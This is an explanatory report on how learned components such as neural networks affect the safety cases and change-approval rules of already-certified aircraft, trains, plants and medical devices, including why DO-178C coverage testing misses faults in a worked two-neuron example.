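# Safety assurance for learned components added to systems that are already certified

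## Certified systems, safety cases and learned components

Airliners, trains, chemical plants and medical devices all need some form of approval before they go into service. The maker has to argue that the system is acceptably safe, and a regulator or an independent assessor has to accept the argument. For the computerised parts, the argument has traditionally concerned hand-written rules, formulas and thresholds that one person specified and another tested. The owner of an approved system may want to add a neural network to do something that hand-written code does badly, such as spotting a person on a railway track in a camera image. The existing argument does not cover components whose behaviour was learned in training, so the owner has to find out how much of it still holds.

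A *legacy system* is an approved system whose safety argument predates any plan for machine learning. A *learned component* is a neural network or any other part that gets its behaviour from training on data.

### How a system gets its approval

The details differ between industries, but the work follows much the same order. Engineers begin with hazard analysis, in which they list the system's functions, ask how each could fail, and work out what harm would follow. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a notional example for an autonomous aircraft. They rate a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic, but rate failure to detect the runway two severity grades lower in a design where conventional subsystems bound and monitor the detector's output. Engineers then assign each function an *integrity level*, a grade of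 rigour that rises with the harm the function's failure could cause.

The pressure shutdown in a chemical plant consists of a sensor, a small computer and a valve. The requirement might be to close the valve when the pressure passes 12 bar. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this and to the tests at 11.9 and 12.1 bar that check it. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires this kind of traceability throughout. Durand and colleagues explain that every requirement must lead to code, test cases and test results, and that there must be no code without a corresponding requirement.

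*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, the French railway SNCF, Thales and other firms, describes independent assessment on European railways. Before anyone can apply for safety approval, an assessor from outside the project examines the equipment together with its *safety case*, and may attach conditions to its use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for one environment therefore proves little about the system's safety in another.

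Aviation relies more on compliance with standards. In the NASA project *Explicate '78*, Holloway (2015) sets out to uncover the assurance case (a near-synonym for safety case) implicit in the standard DO-178C. On this view, aircraft approvals also rest on an argument, but the committee that wrote the standard worked out most of it in advance. An applicant whose component doesn't fit the standard therefore has to supply the missing argument as well as the missing evidence.

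### Integrity levels and target rates

Industry and rail grade their functions by *safety integrity level*, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. Aviation uses *development assurance levels*, from DAL E up to DAL A. The SIL figures in the table come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, as presented in Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*. The aviation figures come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance on airliner systems.

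| Level | Severity of failure (aviation) | Target failures per hour | Target failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | – | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | – | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | – | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | – | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| DAL E | No safety effect | No target | – |
| DAL D | Minor | 10⁻³ or less | – |
| DAL C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | – |
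| DAL B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | – |
| DAL A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | – |

The per-demand column is for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown needed no more than once a year. Functions in frequent or continuous use get an hourly rate. The aviation rates are averages per flight hour over a whole fleet. "Minor" means something like a slight increase in the crew's workload, and "catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

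A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all aircraft systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Even when a system meets this target, the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

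### Random and systematic failure

A valve that sticks because of wear after years of use is an example of a *random hardware failure*. Nobody can predict which valve will stick or when, but a manufacturer can count failures over thousands of valves and quote a rate. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. In the definition Rausand quotes, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove it. Replacing a faulty program with a fresh copy won't help, because the copy has the same bug, and two identical computers running the program side by side will fail at the same moment.

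Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, and this has shaped how it is approved. Nobody measures a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control program. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft engineers divide the numerical targets among the systems but verify only the hardware against them. The software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a rigorous process instead. This is because, according to the FAA, exhaustive tests can find the design errors in a simple system, but a complex one has too many states to list or too many tests to run. Developers of complex systems therefore limit errors through planned, documented checks, and they do more of them where a failure would do more harm. A rating of DAL A reflects how hard developers looked for mistakes in the software, not how many are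 left.

Pai expects regulators to want both a DAL and a numerical target for learned components. Requiring both is new for anything resembling software, and whether it makes sense depends on the kinds of failures a trained network has.

### What a learned component is

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, often millions of them. In supervised learning, which Delseny and colleagues regard as a reasonable first step towards certification, developers collect example inputs paired with the right answers, such as camera images with the runway marked. A training program repeatedly runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The developers then test the network on examples they held back from training.

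If the trained network performs well enough, its developers stop training and install it with its parameters fixed, as a *frozen model*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA distinguishes such "learned" AI from "learning" AI, and that its first approvals will concentrate on learned AI.

A frozen neural network is normally deterministic. It multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so the same image gives the same output every time. Pai starts from this premise, as do Durand and colleagues, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of machine learning as "neither random nor unpredictable". People still often say that neural networks defeat certification because they are non-deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes this argument, claiming that DO-178C presupposes that the same input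 always produces the same output and that a trained network doesn't satisfy this.

Some generative models, including language models, are an exception, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also notes. They choose parts of their output by a weighted random draw, so a fixed model can give two different answers to the same question. An obstacle detector or a valve controller usually makes no such draw. Its developers still need to take some care over the hardware, where Delseny and colleagues mention the effects of floating-point arithmetic and variable response times.

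Where does chance come in, then? Partly in training, which depends on the examples that the developers happened to collect and often on random starting values. When Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", that is fair as a description of training and misleading as a description of the frozen result. The other place is service, because nobody controls which inputs will turn up. Pai uses this second source of chance to define a failure probability for a frozen network:

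P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term w(x) is 1 if the network's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is how often x occurs. Freezing the model fixes w(x), but P(x) still depends on the conditions in which the network operates. Suppose a network misreads signs only when low sun falls on wet tarmac. If one image in 1,000 shows those conditions, its failure probability is one in 1,000. If the aircraft moves to an airport where one image in 50 shows them, the same network's failure probability rises to one in 50, which is twenty times higher.

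So the failures of a frozen network are systematic, like those of any other software, but we can still give them a rate if we specify the conditions in which the network is meant to work. These conditions are called the *operational design domain*. Durand and colleagues ask for an exhaustive list of them, including location, weather, time of day and runway type, along with the proportion in which each should occur. The proportions are needed to define P(x) in the formula, and the failure rate cannot be calculated without it.

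### The missing specification

The harder problem is that nobody wrote down what the network should do for every input. Pai describes a true function, which gives the right response to every input, and notes that it is usually unknown. It is known for the pressure shutdown, since anyone can say what should happen at 12.1 bar, but not for a camera looking down a railway line. Delseny and colleagues show how quickly an attempt to write it down for the camera goes wrong.

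Their example is pedestrian detection. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" captures the intent, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human", which is no easier to recognise in a grid of pixels. They say that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters here because machine learning is most useful for tasks where the words are hardest to define in terms of the data.

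In practice, the training examples stand in for the missing part of the specification. The developers can't define a pedestrian, but they can collect many pictures of pedestrians, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. This seems right. But if the dataset has no wheelchairs, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading the requirements, and the network may still be consistently wrong about wheelchairs. This causes problems at several points in standards that assume explicitly specified behaviour.

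### Adviser, companion or replacement

How much this matters depends on what the network is used for. It matters least when the network only advises a human. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a small neural network to suggest altitudes to the pilot. Because it only makes recommendations, it is DAL D. Pai analyses a similar system in more detail, in which a camera and a network look for No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warn the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The pilot is already supposed to see the signs, so the loss of the alert counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault-tree analysis and an allowance for two signs per flight give the learned component a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, which is far less strict than 10⁻⁹.

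The low grade depends on the human remaining the main safeguard. A crew that comes to rely on the alert may look out of the window less. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so the safety argument for an adviser rests on a judgement that people will keep doing their jobs.

Sometimes the network is given a separate role and the old function stays in place. It might be a second controller, or what Delseny and colleagues call a virtual sensor, a model that infers a physical quantity from other sensors' data and can back up the physical instrument. The step from advising to controlling can be very small. In Pai's example, the equipment that raises the alert can also send a signal to the aircraft's brakes. Pai's analysis excludes the braking function, which would need a different analysis because a false detection could stop the aircraft when the pilot did not intend to.

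When the old function remains alongside the learned component, the safety argument depends on which one prevails when they disagree and on whether a single fault could cause both to give wrong outputs. According to Delseny and colleagues, if a network's uncertainty is well above the risk that the system can accept, careful engineering of the network won't reduce it enough, and something independent has to filter out the network's mistakes. A conventional backup controller is one way to do that.

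The most demanding case is replacement, where the network takes over an approved function and the old implementation is removed. The network must then meet the integrity level assigned to that function. Sometimes the old implementation also supplies the missing specification. One implementation of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, looks up its manoeuvre advice in about 2 gigabytes of tables, and a neural network can do the same job in about 3 megabytes. The tables give the wanted answer for each entry, so the network can be checked against them. For networks that reproduce lookup tables, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a complete check, which runs the network on every point of the discretised input space, compares each answer with the table, and stores all the deviations. The network's error on those points then does not have to be estimated statistically.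 However, a network that faithfully reproduces the tables also reproduces any bad advice in them.

Developers of a network that replaces a person have no such tables to work from. Delseny and colleagues say that interest on the railways centres on tasks that people now perform, especially driving. Detailed regulations and a three-year safety cycle for staff cover that work today. These govern the driver but don't list which images of the track ahead contain an obstacle, so the developers have to collect examples instead.

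## When adding a learned component reopens an approval

An approval covers a particular design. Anyone who changes that design has to work out how much of the approval still applies, a process engineers call *change impact analysis*. The steps are the same for a neural network as for a new door lock, but some are harder for a neural network.

### From the change to the safety case

A railway company might want to add an obstacle warning to an approved train. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a neural network, which is trained to detect people and vehicles on the track and sounds a buzzer in the cab. The company first describes the change, putting the camera, computer, cables and buzzer on a drawing as it would for any other equipment. For the network, it also has to record the exact frozen model, the data used to develop it and the operational design domain. The training data stand in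 for part of the specification, so a supplier who retrains the network on new images has changed the design even if the hardware stays the same.

Engineers then go through the safety case and mark each claim that the change affects. Some effects are physical. For example, the new computer may share a power supply with other cab equipment, or its electrical noise may disturb a signalling receiver. Other effects come from changes in people's behaviour. The existing safety case probably relies on the driver watching the line, and a driver with a buzzer may watch it differently.

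A change can invalidate a safety claim even about equipment it isn't connected to. Suppose a chemical plant has a pressure shutdown that fails once in 1,000 demands, and the pressure reaches the limit once a year. The shutdown can be expected to fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. The owner then installs a learned controller that saves energy by running the plant closer to the limit, and the pressure now reaches it five times a year. The shutdown is unchanged, but it can now be expected to fail when needed about once in 200 years. Because it is now needed more than once a year, it also has to meet a target for failures per hour.

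The next step is to decide whether the change is significant in the legal sense, which differs by sector. The engineers then redo the claims they marked. If those claims are all in one branch of the argument, the engineers can replace that branch and its evidence and keep the rest. If the change removes an assumption that the whole argument depends on, such as the presence of a driver, it is probably better to write a new argument.

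### The legal test in each sector

In aviation, an aircraft model's design is approved through a *type certificate*. To change the design, an applicant must follow the changed product rule, section 21.101 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (*Designation of applicable regulations*), and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application. The FAA can accept an older edition of the rules if it finds that the change isn't significant, or that meeting the newest edition would be impractical or wouldn't materially improve safety. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't preserve the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

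In aviation, whether a change is "significant" mostly determines which edition of the rules applies. A change that isn't significant can still need approval. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the applicant doesn't have to prove the unaffected areas again. *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a new type certificate when a change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation.

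A camera that advises the pilots would hardly change an aircraft's general configuration, but a network that replaced a pilot might well invalidate an assumption behind the certification. For smaller additions, the provision on novel or unusual design features is probably more important. If the existing rules don't provide adequate standards for such a feature, the FAA sets *special conditions* for the project, which must give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. This allows a learned component to enter the certification process before a general standard for it exists, but the applicant may not know at the outset what it will have to prove.

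A company that wants to make a major change to an aircraft it didn't design can apply for a *supplemental type certificate*. The companies behind PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft, chose this route. The changed product rule applies too, so the applicant argues only about its own equipment and what that equipment affects. But an outside company rarely has all the manufacturer's safety analyses, which is a good reason to keep the connections between the learned component and the aircraft few and simple. An application concerning an airliner lasts five years, and an applicant who needs longer has to take a later application date and meet the rules in force on that date. That could be awkward while the standards for learned components are still changing.

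European railways use the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Unless a national rule already settles whether a change is significant, the *proposer* (for instance, the train operator or the manufacturer) first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer judges its significance on six criteria: the consequence of failure, novelty, complexity, the inability to monitor the change, the inability to reverse it, and the accumulation of earlier small changes. A significant change must go through a full risk management process, and an independent assessment body examines both the process and its results. For any other change, the proposer only has to document why it isn't significant. The regulation sets no weights or pass mark for the criteria and leaves the decision to expert judgement.

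Industrial plants have no comparable threshold. The modification clauses of IEC 61508 (clause 7.16 of part 1, and clause 7.8 of part 3 for software) require an impact analysis before any modification to a safety system. If the modification affects functional safety, the engineers return to the earliest affected stage of the development lifecycle and repeat the stages that follow. How much they retest depends partly on the integrity level. For software, IEC 61508 highly recommends revalidating the complete system at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but not at SIL 1. Clause 17 of IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, also requires engineers to return to the first affected stage, and requires authorisation before the work begins. Because these clauses concern the safety system itself, an owner who reads them narrowly could miss the energy-saving controller in the earlier example, which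 changes only the demands on the shutdown.

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through a *510(k)*, a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes lists questions for deciding whether a change meets this standard. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the device back to its cleared specification, generally needs no new submission. A new submission is likely to be necessary if the change brings a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't control, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The manufacturer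 answers these questions itself and keeps the reasoning on file. Adding a network that gives a device a new diagnostic function will usually require a submission, although the FDA can authorise planned updates to a model in advance.

In the EU, devices certified under the older medical directives may stay on sale for a transitional period unless their manufacturers significantly change the design or intended purpose. The consultancy Emergo by UL explains that, under the official guidance, a change ends this protection only if it alters the design or intended purpose and is significant. The manufacturer must then certify the device under the current regulation. For devices already certified under that regulation, manufacturers submit changes that could affect safety or performance to the notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the device.

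| Sector and rule | Test | Who applies it first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US: 14 CFR 21.101 | Is the change significant, taken together with earlier design changes? | FAA | Newest rules for the change and affected areas, with some exceptions; special conditions for novel features |
| Rail, EU: Regulation 402/2013 | If safety is affected, is the change significant on six criteria? | Proposer | Full risk management and independent assessment |
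| Industry: IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Could the modification affect functional safety? | Owner or supplier | Return to the first affected lifecycle stage and repeat the later ones |
| Medical, US: 510(k) rules | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or does it greatly alter the intended use? | Manufacturer | New 510(k) |
| Medical, EU: certificates under the older directives | Is there a change in design or intended purpose, and is it significant? | Manufacturer | Certification under the current regulation |

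In every row except aviation, the organisation that wants the change makes the first decision about how much scrutiny it gets. This works tolerably well for familiar technology because experts broadly agree on what a new valve or display can do. They have much less experience with neural networks.

### Existing products under the EU AI Act

Changes also raise questions under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. An AI system is *high-risk* if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself the product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. This applies even if the system is bought separately. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an add-on or a software update can be high-risk in its own right.

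In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its main duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amended text, the exemption also covers identical units sold later. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of an AI-equipped infusion pump in June 2028 can go on selling identical pumps in 2030, but it loses the exemption if it significantly redesigns the AI system in 2029.

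The exemption applies to the AI system, regardless of how old the surrounding product is. On this reading, if a manufacturer first adds a network in 2029 to a hospital scanner approved in 2015, the network is not exempt.

Under the Act, a *substantial modification* to a system that has already been assessed is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the current user keeps the system. Recital 177 clarifies the term somewhat by treating a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the boundary is still vague. According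 to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about it in June 2026.

How directly the Act applies depends on the sector. Medical devices are in Section A of its first annex, so the requirements for high-risk systems apply to them directly, and the assessor checks them as part of the device's ordinary conformity assessment. Aviation and rail are in Section B, where only a few articles apply directly. Lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for these sectors, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for this purpose.

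Machinery used to be in Section A alongside medical devices. The Omnibus moved it to Section B, and the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a machine maker will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stayed in Section A. As a result, the machinery rules may govern a network that stops a robot arm, while the Act directly governs another network in the same factory that shuts off a gas supply.

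### An obstacle warning on an approved train

The railway company with the camera and buzzer has to go beyond the preliminary question and apply the six rail criteria, because the whole purpose of the warning is to affect safety.

Three of the criteria cause little trouble. The complexity criterion applies to the change, and adding a camera with one output to a buzzer is a fairly simple change to a train, even though the network may have millions of parameters. The change is also easy to reverse, because the driver can switch the equipment off and drive as before, unless the company has meanwhile raised the permitted speed in fog because of the warning. For additionality, the company has to count recent safety-related changes that it judged not to be significant, perhaps a new cab display or altered braking software. The FAA adopted its changed product rule for a similar reason, after finding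 that "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences" (FAA, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, 2013).

The consequence of failure is harder to judge. The company has to consider the credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system under assessment, so the result for the same equipment can depend on where the company draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes only the camera and buzzer, the driver counts as an external barrier, and the worst case might be that the buzzer stays silent but the driver sees the person on the track anyway. If the boundary also includes the driver, who may have come to rely on the buzzer, the worst case is a fatal collision.

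Novelty covers both what is new to the railway sector and what is new to the organisation making the change. The first installation of a learned obstacle detector is likely to be new in both respects. This also makes the later risk assessment harder, because one accepted way to justify a risk is to compare the system with a *reference system* that has already proved acceptably safe in use. A company fitting a new speed alarm can compare it with thousands of older ones, but a company fitting a learned obstacle detector may have no comparable system.

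Monitoring is difficult because missed obstacles are much harder to detect than false alarms. Drivers notice false alarms and complain about them, but a missed obstacle produces no signal, so the company finds out only if the driver reports it or someone reviews the video. Real obstacles are also rare. Suppose the fleet meets 20 in a year and the network misses one in ten on average. The chance of a year without a miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a first year without one would be weak evidence that the network works well. The network may also perform worse if the trains move to a line with different vegetation or lighting, even if the network itself hasn't changed.

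The outcome therefore depends on whether the company counts the driver as a dependable barrier. If it does, a failure of the warning has little consequence, and the company can defend a finding of "not significant" despite the novelty. If it doubts the driver, a failure could lead to a death, and the change is then significant because the company can't show from experience elsewhere that the warning is safe and can't count on noticing if it isn't. For a first installation, "significant" seems the better answer, because it is hard to monitor whether the driver is dependable. If the network could also apply the brakes, a finding of "significant" would be hard to dispute.

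A modified train may need a new authorisation even if the change is found "not significant". The European rules on vehicle authorisation separately require one if the work could adversely affect the train's overall safety level.

### Classing the function as advisory

Companies have an incentive to describe a learned component as an adviser. On the railways, this can replace an independent assessment with a documented decision. In aviation, it can lower the integrity level, as it did for the altitude adviser and the No Entry sign detector described earlier.

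There is a good case for this route because the old safeguards stay in place, the equipment is easy to remove, and a full review could delay a warning that would have saved someone. The company can also see how the network performs in service before anyone depends on it. Reviewing a warning buzzer as strictly as an automatic driver would probably reduce the number of buzzers installed without making trains safer.

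Simple arithmetic supports the argument up to a point. Let d be the share of obstacles that the driver misses without the warning, and m the share that the network misses. Let d′ be the share of the network's misses that the driver misses too. If the driver always responds to the buzzer, the combined miss rate is m × d′, so the warning helps as long as

m × d′ < d

Suppose the driver alone misses one obstacle in 100 and the network misses one in ten. If the driver stays just as alert and the two miss obstacles independently, together they miss one in 1,000. But if reliance on the buzzer makes the driver miss one in five of the obstacles that the network misses, together they miss one in 50, twice as many as the driver would miss without the warning. The warning makes no difference overall if the driver misses one in ten of those obstacles. The driver's attention can therefore drop a fair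 amount before the warning does harm, though some of that margin may be gone from the start, because fog and darkness make obstacles harder to see for both the driver and the camera.

The case against the advisory route is that nobody outside the company may ever check d′. The company itself classes the component as advisory, based on an assumption about human behaviour, and then no longer needs the independent assessor who might have questioned that assumption. The route also makes it easy to expand the component's role in small steps. A company might install a buzzer this year, relax a speed restriction the next and connect the brakes the year after, each time citing the good record of the previous arrangement. The additionality criterion is meant to catch this, but the proposer applies it.

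The AI Act leaves less room for relabelling. Its amended definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance. An obstacle warning assists the driver, but its purpose is to prevent collisions. The European Commission's draft guidelines list detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a preventive safety function. Calling the same product a comfort feature may not avoid the classification either, because a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For a train, high-risk status takes effect mainly through future rail rules, so for now the proposer's judgement on the six criteria matters more.

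On balance, the advisory route is reasonable for a first installation if the company measures the driver's attention. It could record video on every trip, have people label a sample of it, and compare how early drivers brake with and without the buzzer. The rail regulation doesn't prevent a proposer from bringing in an independent assessor voluntarily, and a company that intends to connect the brakes later will need one at that point.

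## Where the existing standards fail for trained models

The developers of a neural network that can apply a train's brakes must follow the railway software standard, EN 50128 or its 2023 successor EN 50716, as well as the railway rules on changes. The equivalent software standards are DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 61508-3 for industrial plants and IEC 62304 for medical devices. All of these standards were designed for programs that people write from requirements and that other people can read.

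In spring 2021, two groups published the founding analyses of how trained models depart from what existing software standards assume. In one of these, a white paper, Delseny and colleagues point out that a learned component gets its behavior from data instead of the instructions that define a classical algorithm. Most checks in a software standard are checks on instructions. Delseny and colleagues sort the resulting difficulties into seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness and verifiability.

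The other analysis came from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021; European edition ER-022) assesses whether the standards for airborne and ground-based systems are compatible with the usual way of developing machine learning. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* describes the report as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee wrote it to prepare for a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) point out in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that the report identifies gaps without going into the individual objectives of each standard, and they examine the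 objectives of DO-178C themselves.

### A pressure shutdown with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show most of the problems. Suppose an engineer replaces the rule "close the valve when the pressure passes 12 bar" with a trained network. Its input is the pressure p, and it has two *neurons*, the units that do a network's arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its input by one number and adds another, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This last step is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Suppose training produces the following formula, and the valve closes whenever the score is above zero:

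score = max(0, p − 12) − 2 × max(0, p − 16)

| Pressure (bar) | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Valve | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Open | Yes |
| 12.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Closed | Yes |
| 17 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Closed | Yes |
| 21 | 9 | 5 | −1 | Open | No |

The network gives the right answer at every pressure below 20 bar, but at 20 bar and above it leaves the valve open, when closing it matters most. This could happen if the training data stopped at 18 bar, which is plausible because the pressure in a plant rarely gets that high.

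**Complete requirements.** The shutdown has a complete requirement but, as explained earlier, a pedestrian detector doesn't. The standards rely on complete requirements at every later stage, because testers derive their tests from the requirements and then use them to check whether there are enough tests. Engineers can sometimes write a complete requirement by narrowing the task. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, mentions standards that define person detection as a certain number of measurement samples returning a value within a tolerance. That definition probably suits a scanner guarding a robot better than a camera on a train.

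**Traceability.** An engineer can trace the 12 in the formula to the requirement, but no requirement includes 16 bar or a factor of 2. If a programmer had written those numbers by hand, a reviewer would have asked for a requirement that explains them. Almost every number in a trained network lacks one. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match a network's parameters to particular functions, and conclude that a trained model can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

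**Review by reading.** A patient reader could find the fault in this formula by working through it by hand. The code for a network with a million parameters is no harder to read, since it repeats the same few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can tell from the parameter values what the network will do. DO-178C has a category for data that change a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables. If the parameters were treated as such data, the developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple tables and impossible for large networks.

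### Full code coverage from two tests

*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program's code the tests execute. If the requirements-based tests never reach some of the code, that code may be doing something nobody asked for, or the tests or requirements may be incomplete.

DO-178C has three measures of structural coverage. *Statement coverage*, which applies from DAL C upwards, requires the tests to execute every statement. DAL B adds *decision coverage*, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. DAL A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for decisions that combine several conditions, such as "if the pressure is above 12 bar and the maintenance override is off, close the valve". MC/DC requires the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program, make every condition and every decision come out both true and false, and show that each condition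 can change the decision's outcome on its own.

Three tests are enough for the valve example. In the first, both conditions are true and the valve closes. The second changes only the pressure from the first test, the third changes only the override from the first test, and the valve stays open both times. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

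The program for the two-neuron network might look like this:

```
score = 0
for each neuron:
    z = weight * pressure + offset
    if z > 0:
        output = z
    else:
        output = 0
    score = score + output_weight * output
if score > 0:
    close valve
```

The natural tests are at 11.9 and 12.1 bar, on either side of the limit. At 12.1 bar, z is positive for the first neuron and negative for the second, so the program runs both branches of the inner decision. The score is positive, so the program also closes the valve, and this one test executes every statement. At 11.9 bar, the final decision is false. Each decision contains only one condition, so the two tests also achieve full MC/DC, the coverage required of software whose failure could destroy an airliner. The network passes both tests but leaves the valve open at 21 bar.

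An assessor might object that the two neurons share one piece of code, and ask for a separate branch for each. That takes one more test with the second neuron active, and the network passes such a test at 17 bar. A stricter assessor might require every combination of active and inactive neurons. Only three can occur in this network, and the same three tests cover them, but they don't reveal the fault because 17 and 21 bar produce the same combination. This measure also becomes unworkable in a larger network, since 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, although many may never occur.

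Coverage works much better on hand-written code. A programmer would probably have to write something like "if the pressure is 20 bar or more, leave the valve open" to create the same fault. The tests at 11.9 and 12.1 bar would never reach the action in that line, so someone would ask why it was there. The network's fault is in the factor of 2. With a factor of 1, the score would stay at 4 at every pressure above 16 bar and the valve would close as it should. The dangerous network and the corrected one have the same code, pass the same three tests and achieve the same coverage.

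Larger networks behave the same way. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. They conclude that developers can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for a network but need other activities to find unintended behaviour.

A competent tester would also try extreme pressures and soon find this fault, which is easy when the input is a single number. But a camera image consists of perhaps a million numbers, and nobody can list the extremes worth trying.

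### Debugging, service history and separation

To repair the shutdown, an engineer only has to change one number. In a network of realistic size, nobody knows which number to change, so developers usually add examples of the failed case and train again, which can alter every parameter. It can also be hard to tell what went wrong. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error:

- an approximation error, where no setting of the parameters gives the right function;
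- an estimation error, where the training data are an imperfect sample;
- an optimisation error, where training stops short of the best available setting.

If missing data caused the fault in the shutdown, the fault is an estimation error, because two neurons can represent a correct rule. When a network misses a pedestrian, the miss alone doesn't show which kind of error caused it.

Retraining also makes it harder for engineers to limit what they recheck after a repair. In conventional software, they check the module they changed and any others it affects. A network is usually a single module, so retraining changes all of it, and the earlier test results no longer apply. Rerunning the tests may take little effort, but the new network may have lost some ability that the tests don't measure.

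If a network gets 100 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, its developers can train it on those 100, but the images then no longer provide an independent test. Developers therefore accept some errors and estimate how often they will occur, whereas software standards are mainly concerned with finding and removing faults. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) says that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical methods could in theory fill the gap, but their use for safety-related software is controversial.

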